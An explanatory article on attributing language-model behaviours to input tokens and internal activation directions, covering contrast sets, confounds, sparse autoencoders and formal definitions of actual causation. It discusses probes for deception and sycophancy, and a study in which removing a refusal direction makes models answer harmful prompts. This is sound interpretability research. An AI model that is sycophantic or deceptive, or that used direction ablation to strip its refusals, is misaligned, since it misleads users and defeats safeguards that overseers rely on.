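# Attributing model behaviour to input features and internal activation directions

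## What does it mean for an input or an internal direction to be responsible for a behaviour?

In language model research, attribution means tracing a model's output back to parts of its input or internal computation. A language model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Some continuations show recognisable behaviours, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or deceiving them, and researchers want to know what causes these behaviours. In one family of methods, researchers find a direction in the model's internal state that separates cases with the behaviour from cases without it. They then score each part of the prompt, or each component of the network, by how far it moves the state along that direction.

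Such scores can lead people to describe an input as responsible for a behaviour. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) sorted a model's answers to 855 prompts containing wrong claims into sycophantic and resistant ones. Using a related, gradient-based score, it found that words marking someone as an authority received disproportionate attribution when the answer was sycophantic. Suppose a user writes "I am a professor of medicine" and claims that antibiotics cure influenza, and the model agrees. Asking whether the credential caused the agreement can mean several things, and distinguishing them requires a little knowledge of how the model works.

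### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as alternating between attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions, while an MLP processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which at any point equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax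 function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Real activations have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the embedding is (1, 0), an attention layer adds (2, −1) and an MLP adds (−1, 2), then the activation is (2, 1). We can picture it as an arrow from the origin to that point.

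A direction is a vector whose length we ignore. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). To take the dot product of an activation with this unit vector, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. For the activation (2, 1), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is its projection, the distance it extends along the direction. The activation (4, −3) has projection 0 because it is at a right angle to the direction. The cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length, which for (2, 1) is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine, so "aligned" can mean either that an activation extends far along the direction or that it points the same way.

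Researchers work with directions partly because single entries of an activation vector carry no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A behaviour vector is a direction that separates cases with a behaviour from cases without it. For example, *Neural Transparency* (2025) takes the activation at the last token of a chatbot's system prompt, projects it onto the vector for a character trait, and interprets a positive value as expression of the trait.

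The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so we can split the total of 2 in the example into alignment scores of 0.6 for the embedding, 0.4 for the attention layer and 1.0 for the MLP. The MLP accounts for half of the projection, but it is not necessarily responsible for half of the behaviour, because the projection is measured in the middle of the network and the behaviour occurs at the output.

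### Turning a behaviour into a number

Finding the causes of a behaviour also requires a number, Y, that measures the behaviour itself. When a single token shows the behaviour, the usual choice is a logit difference. If "Yes" has a logit of 5 and "No" a logit of 3, then Y = 2. For a longer text, Y can be the log-probability of the whole completion. If a completion has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, their joint probability is 0.1, so Y is the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use the negative of this quantity, the log-loss, to look for what made a model produce a bad answer.

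When many different wordings would count as the behaviour, researchers sample answers and have a second model judge them. Y is then the average rating, or the fraction of answers judged to show the behaviour. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a judge model rates each response from 0 to 100 for a trait, and the researchers separately record the projection onto the trait's vector and the decision, such as the dollars shared in a bargaining game. Measuring the three separately is good practice because the projection can rise without the decision changing.

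The choice of measure can change which inputs or components get credit for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A yes-or-no measure is cruder still, because it misses every contribution that fails to cross the threshold and may give all the credit to the one that does. They trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead when a run starts out favouring the wrong answer. In that case, any damage that flattens the model's output also narrows the gap between the two answers' logits, and so looks like a step towards the right answer.

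### Compared with what?

Let Y(x) be the value of Y when the input is x. A causal claim compares Y(x) with Y(x′), where x′ is an alternative input that the claim must specify. In an invented example, Y is 2 when the user claims to be a professor of medicine, 1.5 when the user claims to be a student of medicine, and 0.5 when the sentence is missing. The effect of the professor credential is 0.5 relative to the student claim and 1.5 relative to no claim. Both figures are correct, because the first measures the effect of rank and the second measures the effect of including the introduction at all.

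Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with an Italian translation locates the parts of the model that handle language, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Internal quantities also need an alternative to be compared with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replace the projection on a direction with its average over a large range of prompts. Setting the projection to zero would make a different comparison, and zero is not a natural default value for an activation.

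### Four things that "contributed to" can mean

The weakest claim is that the feature and the behaviour tend to occur together. For example, prompts that mention credentials get more agreement than prompts that don't, perhaps only because people with credentials also write more assertively. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example for internal activations in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

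Total effect is a stronger sense of responsibility. It is the change in Y, Y(x) − Y(x′), when the feature is changed and everything downstream is allowed to respond. Researchers can measure it on one prompt or average it over many. A nonzero total effect shows that the feature makes a difference, but not how.

An indirect effect is the part of that difference that passes through a chosen internal component, such as the direction for sycophancy. The credential might push the activation along that direction. It might also mark the topic as medical and make the correct facts easier to retrieve, which works against agreement. If the route through the direction adds 1.5 to Y and the other route subtracts 1.5, the total effect is zero even though the indirect effect through the direction is 1.5.

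Actual causation concerns a single case, such as whether a particular credential caused a particular answer. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts it with general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The claim that one man's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year is about actual causation, and the general statement does not prove it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make a similar distinction for directions inside a network. They argue that a gradient identifies directions that could push the model towards a completion. Their attribution score also requires the direction to be active in the given prompt, so it aims to identify the directions that actually pushed the model towards that completion.

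Joshi and colleagues arrange such claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals about a particular case at the top. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Counterfactuals are hard to test in most sciences because nobody can rerun history, but a researcher can run the same prompt through a network with the same weights and one activation altered. Joshi and colleagues stress that the researcher must still decide which other variables stay fixed while that one changes.

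### Necessary and sufficient causes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when that component alone is active. Heimersheim and Nanda test both properties with activation patching, which copies activations between runs on two similar prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not. If copying an activation from the first run into the second brings the behaviour back, that activation was sufficient to restore it. If copying from the second run into the first destroys the behaviour, the activation that was replaced was necessary to maintain it.

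The tests can disagree completely. Suppose the output needs both A and B. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, while spoiling either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one works and spoiling either one does no harm. This second case occurs in transformers, where some attention heads are backups that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the experiment would show only about 30% of the disabled head's contribution. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues object to calling a set of components "the mechanism" after a patching experiment has changed the output. The experiment shows that intervening there is enough, but another pathway may be enough as well.

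### Actual causes

The law's usual test of causation is "but for": A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. This test fails when there are redundant causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines that lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match in it, where either is enough to burn it down. The forest would still burn if either one were removed, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire. Prompts can have the same structure. Suppose the professor adds "I am absolutely certain", and either phrase is enough to make the model agree. The model still agrees if only one phrase is deleted, so on a yes-or-no measure each phrase has a total effect of zero.

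Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by letting it run under a contingency. They describe a situation with variables and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, the outcome depends on the event, and this setting does not interfere with the process that really produced the outcome.
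3. The event has no idle parts. (Dropping a match qualifies; dropping a match and sneezing does not.)

The lightning passes the test because, if there had been no match, the fire would have depended on the lightning. The credential also passes, because the model's behaviour would depend on it if the user expressed no certainty.

The main difficulty is deciding which contingencies to allow. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle treats both throws alike, so both count as causes. Adding variables for whether each rock hits distinguishes them, because Billy's rock hit nothing. Halpern's 2015 version of the definition uses this difference by allowing other variables to be frozen only at the values they actually had.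 If we freeze "Billy's rock does not hit" and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. No allowed freezing makes Billy's throw a cause. The stricter rule also changes the result in the forest fire example, because the match must now stay dropped. The lightning alone no longer counts as a cause of the fire, only as part of a cause that consists of the lightning and the match together.

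No definition of actual causation has won general acceptance. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern–Pearl family of definitions by far the most influential and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition right. What counts as a cause also depends on the variables chosen, which Halpern and Pearl regard as a strength because it shifts the dispute to which model better represents the world. Anyone analysing a neural network must make this choice. The variables might be tokens, attention heads or directions, and the causes identified may differ with each. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition to neural network predictions.

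An event either is a cause or is not. To grade causes, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. The professor's credential has one redundant partner, so k = 1 and its degree is 1/2.

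These degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't be read as shares. They sum to 6 in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, whereas alignment scores are defined so that they sum to the projection. The degrees are also not moral judgements, which would need to consider an agent's intentions and the other actions open to it, and Chockler and Halpern leave out both. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) treats the degree of responsibility as an attribution score for a classifier's input features. One can compute this score by changing the inputs and observing the output, without examining the network's internals.

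By contrast, an alignment score in its simplest form is computed from the network's internal activations in a single run, without specifying an alternative input or using Y. Reading causal responsibility into such a score is an instance of a wider habit. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They graded the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so some of the gap may be loose vocabulary. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that none of the ten papers they checked had a section stating the assumptions under which a causal conclusion would follow, although six discussed such assumptions in part. The question for alignment scores is therefore which of the four claims (association, total effect, indirect effect or actual causation) they support, and under what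 assumptions.

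## How is a behaviour's activation vector found, and what does it pick up?

An alignment score measures movement along a behaviour vector, so it can't be more specific to the behaviour than the vector is. Researchers usually compute the vector from a contrast set of examples with and without the behaviour. When the examples come in pairs, let a⁺ be the activation from the example that shows the behaviour, a⁻ the activation from the one that doesn't, and δ = a⁺ − a⁻ their difference.

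### Five ways to compute the vector

The most common recipe is difference of means. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two halves, the vector is

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

which equals the average of the δs. Two pairs with differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) give v = (2, 0), because the pairs agree on the first entry and cancel on the second. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) averages over about 50 pairs per behaviour. It points out that people use the name loosely, even for recipes that subtract a single pair without averaging.

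Logistic regression instead trains a classifier by fitting a weight vector w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^(−(w·a + b))) is close to 1 for activations with the behaviour and close to 0 for the rest. The behaviour vector is w. Unlike the difference of means, w depends on how widely the activations scatter. This effect is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis, a related method that Braun (2025) uses for comparison in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Its direction is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1, and the class means differ by 2 on each. The difference of means is (2, 2), while the discriminant direction is (0.5, 2), which relies mostly on the less noisy entry.

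A third method takes the first principal component of the paired differences δ, which is the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u·δ)² over all pairs. Squaring discards the signs, so this direction follows the largest differences even when they point in opposite directions. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their mean is (1, 0), but their first principal component is (0, 1), along which the two differences have opposite signs.

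A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides directions that don't depend on a contrast set. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list of latent values f = g(W_enc·a + b_enc), where g prevents negative values. Its decoder reconstructs the activation as â = W_dec·f + b_dec. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses a typical training objective, which is to minimise ‖a − â‖² + β‖f‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises large or numerous latent values. Each latent has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. A researcher looks for a latent that is active when the behaviour occurs and uses its decoder direction as the behaviour vector.

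Finally, researchers can train the vector. They add a vector to the activations at one layer and adjust it by gradient descent to maximise the total log-probability of completions that show the behaviour. This is the only one of the five recipes that optimises the model's output directly, so it may find a vector that produces the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### From one pair to a vector

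Braun illustrates difference of means with myopia, a preference for small immediate rewards. The prompt offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars in a week and (B) 10 dollars now. One copy of the prompt ends with "(B", the myopic answer, and the other with "(A". Llama-2-7B-Chat processes each copy separately. Braun records the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream after layer 13 of 32, at the token for the letter, and subtracts the "(A" numbers from the "(B" numbers. The vector is the average of 250 such differences. That is enough pairs for a stable result. In most of the 36 datasets Braun studied, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs.

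The choice of layer 13 follows *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tried every layer and found that steering worked best there. Others choose the layer where the vector best separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) measures this separation by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it (0.5 is chance). In the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this criterion selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. The choice of layer matters because the vector's direction can change with depth. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that vectors for character traits change direction sharply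 between certain layers, which are not the layers where activations in general change most.

A researcher must also choose which tokens to read and how to pool them into one activation or score. Common options are to take the last token, average over tokens, or learn a weight for each. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best option depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Signs that a conversation is high-stakes can appear anywhere in it, and averaging gave an AUROC of up to 0.774 on unfamiliar conversations, compared with 0.687 for the last token. Their sycophancy examples were short replies that followed a template and differed only at the end. For these, the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on a new subject, and averaging did worst.

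### Confounds in the contrast set

The two runs in the myopia example differ in the letter as well as in the choice, so δ reflects both. Suppose each difference has the form βb + γc + noise, where b is the direction for the behaviour, c is the direction for some other property, and β and γ say how much each property differs within that pair. Averaging over many pairs removes the noise and leaves

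v ≈ (average β)·b + (average γ)·c.

If B always marks the myopic answer, the average γ is not zero, and adding more pairs of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong vector. Tan and colleagues therefore randomised the letters. Their vectors still steered the model towards one letter more easily than towards the other, so balancing the contrast set didn't remove every effect of the format.

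The subject matter of the examples can also be a confound. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared balanced data for ten concepts with data in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. With one version of the mean-difference method, the skew reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

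Changing the estimator doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied a task with two labels, entailment and contradiction. When a model's mistakes fall mostly on one label, a vector meant to capture reasoning mainly captures a preference for the other label. Using the first principal component instead of the difference of means led to the same failure, with accuracy on entailment examples falling to 44.2%.

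### Matched pairs for deception and sycophancy

Careful pairing removes a confound by making it identical in both halves of each pair. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio reused a design from earlier work and started from 306 true facts. The system prompt says the assistant is honest in one half of each pair and deceptive in the other. The assistant's reply is the same in both, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so topic, wording and length cancel out. The reply stops before the model has committed to the truth or a lie. They read activations only from this reply, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" in the system prompt would make the two halves trivial to tell apart.

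The instruction does not cancel, because attention carries information about it forward into the reply. The vector could therefore represent having been told to deceive, and results on two further test sets suggest that it partly does. In the first set, the honest and deceptive answers are again word-for-word identical and only the scenario differs. Four of the five detectors that Bajwa and Poesio built scored above 0.95 on it. In the second set, the answers differ, and the best detector reached only 0.706. The model's size may also contribute to this lower score, because earlier researchers reached 0.964 on the second set with a 70-billion-parameter model.

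In one sycophancy pair, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply agrees, and the candid reply says it is in Kyrgyzstan. Bajwa and Poesio again read activations only from the reply, and both replies follow the same claimed credential and false statement. But the sycophantic reply also echoes the user. To weaken this confound, they included cases in which the user is right and the assistant honestly agrees. These cases make up 29% of the candid examples.

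The honest agreements reduce the echo confound but don't remove it. All of the sycophantic replies echo the user, and so do 29% of the candid ones, so a difference of means still contains about 71% of the echo component it would have had without the honest agreements. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that their detectors may partly measure the echo, because they did not test sycophantic replies against honest agreements alone. Truth is a larger problem because every sycophantic reply in the set is false and every candid reply is true, so a direction for false statements would separate the two classes just as well. Ruling that out would require false replies that contradict the user, such as one that places Bishkek in France.

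### Before or after the behaviour

The vector also depends on whether the researcher reads activations before or after the behaviour appears in the text. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built vectors to make a model mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. The text used to build each vector contained a prompt asking for the behaviour, an answer showing it, or both. They added each vector to the model in the same way and counted a success when a judge model found the behaviour in readable text. The table gives the average success rates.

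| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors come from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces the behaviour. Vectors computed only from text that already contains the behaviour work worst. Ye and colleagues argue that answers help only to the extent that the model is still continuing the behaviour as it writes them. To test this, they computed a direction from activations just before the behaviour and removed it from the prompt-and-answer vectors. The success rate on Gemma-2-9B-IT fell from 0.521 to 0.305. These rates are the best over many layers and strengths, so they overstate what a single preselected setting would achieve. But the prompt-only vector still beat the answer-only one when Ye and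 colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

Activations just before the behaviour are also confounded by the question and the chat format, which they encode. Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for the same final question without the instructions and examples that call for the behaviour. This closer match raised the success of difference-of-means vectors on Gemma to 0.863, from 0.601 with ordinary negative examples.

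Braun found that how well a vector steered depended much less on its source. Vectors from seven prompt formats steered about equally well on average, even though the cosine similarity between them was as low as 0.07. The findings may differ because Braun measured the logits of multiple-choice answers, while Ye and colleagues judged free text.

### Other personas and conversations

Most contrast sets use the model in its default role as a helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed the vectors for traits such as assertiveness while the model played other characters. A trait's vector changed with the character, and so did how well it worked for detection and steering.

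Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether a vector found in the default assistant still predicts preferences when the persona changes. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a preference score for each task, and fitted a vector that predicts the score from the activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the assistant's preferences at 0.867. They then prompted the model to play an evil character, whose preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. The assistant's vector still predicted the evil character's preferences, but with a correlation of only 0.243.

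Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower on this direction than matched benign ones for the assistant, but 1.15 higher for the evil character. A control that used a separate text-encoding model on the same conversations showed no such change of sign, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. The direction seems to track what the current character prefers. Someone who tested it only on the assistant could easily have mistaken it for a harmlessness direction.

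Such a change can also happen within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used logistic regression to find a direction that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the false answers moved to the "true" end. They suspected a confound, because in ordinary conversation the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. Adding opposite-day examples to the contrast set removed that overlap and produced a direction that still separated true from false answers on opposite day.

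That direction still reversed in other conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed one conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model describes the powers of chakras. Answers to questions about the conversation's topic moved to the opposite end of the direction, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. A contrast set can rule out an alternative explanation only if its examples separate that explanation from the behaviour.

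### Predicting whether a vector will work

In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that difference-of-means vectors are often unreliable. On several of their 40 datasets, adding the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour on almost half of the inputs. Later work found two properties of the contrast set that predict this unreliability before anyone steers the model.

One is agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences δ and the vector v. When the differences point in many directions, they cancel in the average and v is short. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as v in the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. If all the differences have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even in the best datasets a typical difference is about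 60 degrees from v.

The other property is separation. Braun projects every activation onto v and computes

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the projections in each class. Both agreement and d′ predicted stronger steering and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way, compared with around half in the six least steerable.

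Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the result to six models and 38 datasets. They measured separation by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two classes. Steering strength correlated with this ratio at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and with agreement at 0.63 to 0.82. To see why, they made artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and that direction.

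This is good evidence that the predictors detect noise, but they can't be expected to detect confounds. In the artificial data, every feature except the true one had the same distribution in both classes, so there were no confounds. If B had marked the myopic answer in every pair in Braun's example, the shared letter difference would probably have raised both agreement and separation, and the vector would have been less specific to myopia.

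### Splitting the vector into SAE latents

One way to look for confounds is to pass the behaviour vector through an SAE and see which latents become active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that the result can mislead. They computed a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs on Gemma 2 2B. The most active latent had a value of 95.04 for this vector and 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active latents were the same for both vectors, so readers could learn almost nothing about corrigibility from the list.

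The cause is the encoder's constant term, b_enc. Researchers train SAEs on whole activations, which contain large components that are present for any text. The constant term offsets these components. Subtracting a⁻ from a⁺ removes them from the behaviour vector, so the constant has nothing to offset and activates latents by itself. Scaling up the vector doesn't restore the missing components.

A second problem is that SAE latents cannot take negative values, while the difference between two activations often has negative components. Mayne and colleagues found that, of the latents active on either half of the pairs, 51.2% were more active on the half without corrigibility. The SAE can only set such a latent to zero, and it may also activate an unrelated latent that points roughly the opposite way. In one case, the vector had a strong negative component along a latent that was active on the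 non-corrigible prompts. The SAE set that latent to zero and instead activated one with a cosine of −0.82 to it, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding a⁺ and a⁻ separately, then subtracting the latent values. This gives the SAE ordinary activations and allows negative differences, but introduces two reconstruction errors per pair. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a new SAE on behaviour vectors and leaves out the decoder's constant term.

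Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show what the vector contains. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can perfectly reconstruct activations that vary along a single direction v. For any unit vector u at a right angle to v, two latents can point along cos θ·v + sin θ·u and cos θ·v − sin θ·u. Their sum is 2 cos θ·v, because the u parts cancel. A different vector u′ gives another pair that works equally well. When θ is close to 90 degrees, the latents in one pair are almost at right angles to those in the other, so a researcher interpreting the two pairs could describe the same vector in two unrelated ways.

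## How does alignment with the vector become a score for each input and component?

Researchers can score either the network's components or parts of the prompt against a behaviour vector. To score components, they split the activation's projection onto the vector into one term for each component that wrote to the activation. To score parts of the prompt, they either trace those terms back to token positions or edit the prompt and measure how much the projection changes. These methods can give different scores, and even when the scores match exactly, they can differ from the effects on the model's behaviour.

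### One term for each component

Let u = v/‖v‖ be the unit vector along the behaviour vector v. After n layers, the residual stream at one token position is

a = e + (o₁ + m₁) + … + (oₙ + mₙ),

where e is the token's embedding, and oₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention layer and MLP in layer k. Because projections add,

u·a = u·e + (u·o₁ + u·m₁) + … + (u·oₙ + u·mₙ).

Each term on the right is an alignment score. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so each u·oₖ splits into one score per head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, so a vector from the residual stream after 12 layers gives 397 scores: one for the embedding, 384 for heads and 12 for MLPs. All of them can be computed from a single run of the model.

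Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, applied this to refusal in four open-weight models. Their v is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. Each component c has its own difference of means, v_c, and together these add up to v. The component's share of the vector is

(v_c·v)/‖v‖².

The shares of all components add up to 1, but individual shares can be negative. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 had negative shares, which means harmful prompts made them write against the refusal direction. Attention layers had the largest individual shares in all four models.

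Siu and colleagues also looked for a small set of components sufficient to control refusal. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of those components and counted how many harmful prompts the model then answered. The sets they found made up only 50–63% of v, but this removal had 88–101% of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream itself. Judging by their shares, Qwen's two negative MLPs work against refusal, yet dropping them from its set would have lowered the success rate by about 0.1. A component's share of the vector can therefore be a poor guide to its share of the effect.

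An alignment score counts only what a component writes directly along v. Suppose a request is harmful, and an early head copies that information to the last token using a direction at a right angle to v. A later MLP reads this information and writes 3 units along v. The MLP scores 3 and the head scores 0, even though the MLP would have written nothing without the head.

### Splitting a head by source token

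An attention head that writes at position t reads from position t and every earlier one. It gives each position j a weight A(t, j), and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each weight by a value vector V(j), which it computes from the activation at j, and a matrix W_O converts the result into a contribution to the residual stream. The head's alignment score is therefore a sum over source positions, and the term for position j is

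A(t, j) × (u·W_O V(j)).

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used this split to explain a linear classifier that identifies the relation between two entities in a text, such as a bridge crossing a river. The classifier's input is what each head writes just before the model generates the second entity. To score a token, they kept only the part of each head's contribution that came from that token's position and multiplied it by the classifier's weights. In one text about a bridge, the high-scoring tokens included "crosses the river" and "Bridge".

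The evidence for a relation usually comes from several positions. With five relations to choose from, a classifier was about 90% accurate when it used each head's full contribution, but about 65% accurate when it used only the part from the last token of the first entity.

Popovič and Färber caution that their scores explain the classifier's decision, not the language model's computation. The same caution applies to a behaviour vector from a contrast set, because a researcher chose that direction and the model may not use it.

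The output of an MLP doesn't split by source token in the same way, because an MLP is not linear. Popovič and Färber approximate the split by saving, from the normal run, the MLP's internal gates, which control how much of each signal passes through. They then apply the saved gates to each head's contribution separately. This assumes the gates would have been the same if any one contribution had been missing.

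### Dot product, cosine or distance from an average

How a researcher measures alignment can change the ranking of components. Suppose the vector is u = (1, 0). On the current prompt, component A writes (3, 4) and component B writes (2, 0). Over many ordinary prompts, A writes (2.5, 4) on average and B writes (0.5, 0).

| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with u | 3 | 2 | A |
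| Cosine with u | 0.6 | 1 | B |
| Dot product after subtracting the component's average | 0.5 | 1.5 | B |

A has the larger dot product because its output is longer. B has the larger cosine because its output points exactly along u. Subtracting the averages also favours B, because A writes almost the same thing on every prompt, so little of its dot product of 3 is due to this prompt. If B's average were (1.9, 0), its score would drop to 0.1 and A would be ahead again, while the cosines would stay the same.

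Cosines can't serve as shares because the cosines of separate components don't sum to the cosine of their combined output. A and B together write (5, 4), which has a cosine of about 0.78 with u, less than B has alone. Dot products do sum, but they scale with the activations and the vector. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) scores a head's activation by its raw dot product with that head's difference of means. This works for ranking texts on one head, but across heads, the one with the longer vector tends to get larger scores.

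Scale varies even more between models. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports average activation lengths of 39.6 for a Llama model, 783.2 for a Qwen model and 22.7 for a Mistral model. A projection of 20 would be about half the average activation length in the Llama model, under 3% in the Qwen model and almost 90% in the Mistral model. Within each model, lengths varied by only about 10% around the average, so projection and cosine should usually rank whole activations similarly. The choice between them matters more for components, whose outputs can differ greatly in length.

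A high cosine may also reflect what all activations have in common. In the same three models, random pairs of activations had average cosines of 0.346, 0.618 and 0.205. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the activations of a small language model into clusters and found that subtracting the overall average reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002, so nearly all of their similarity came from that average.

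A few very large entries can dominate a cosine too. When *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared directions between two models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the split of the data. For its main results, the paper divides each entry by that entry's standard deviation before taking the cosine.

Subtracting an average can change how components rank on a direction, because each component has its own average, but it doesn't change how whole activations rank, because every projection shifts by the same amount. The researcher must also choose which prompts to average over. Siu and colleagues use harmless prompts, so their shares measure what components do differently when a request is harmful. Averaging over all prompts would instead compare each component with its behaviour on prompts in general.

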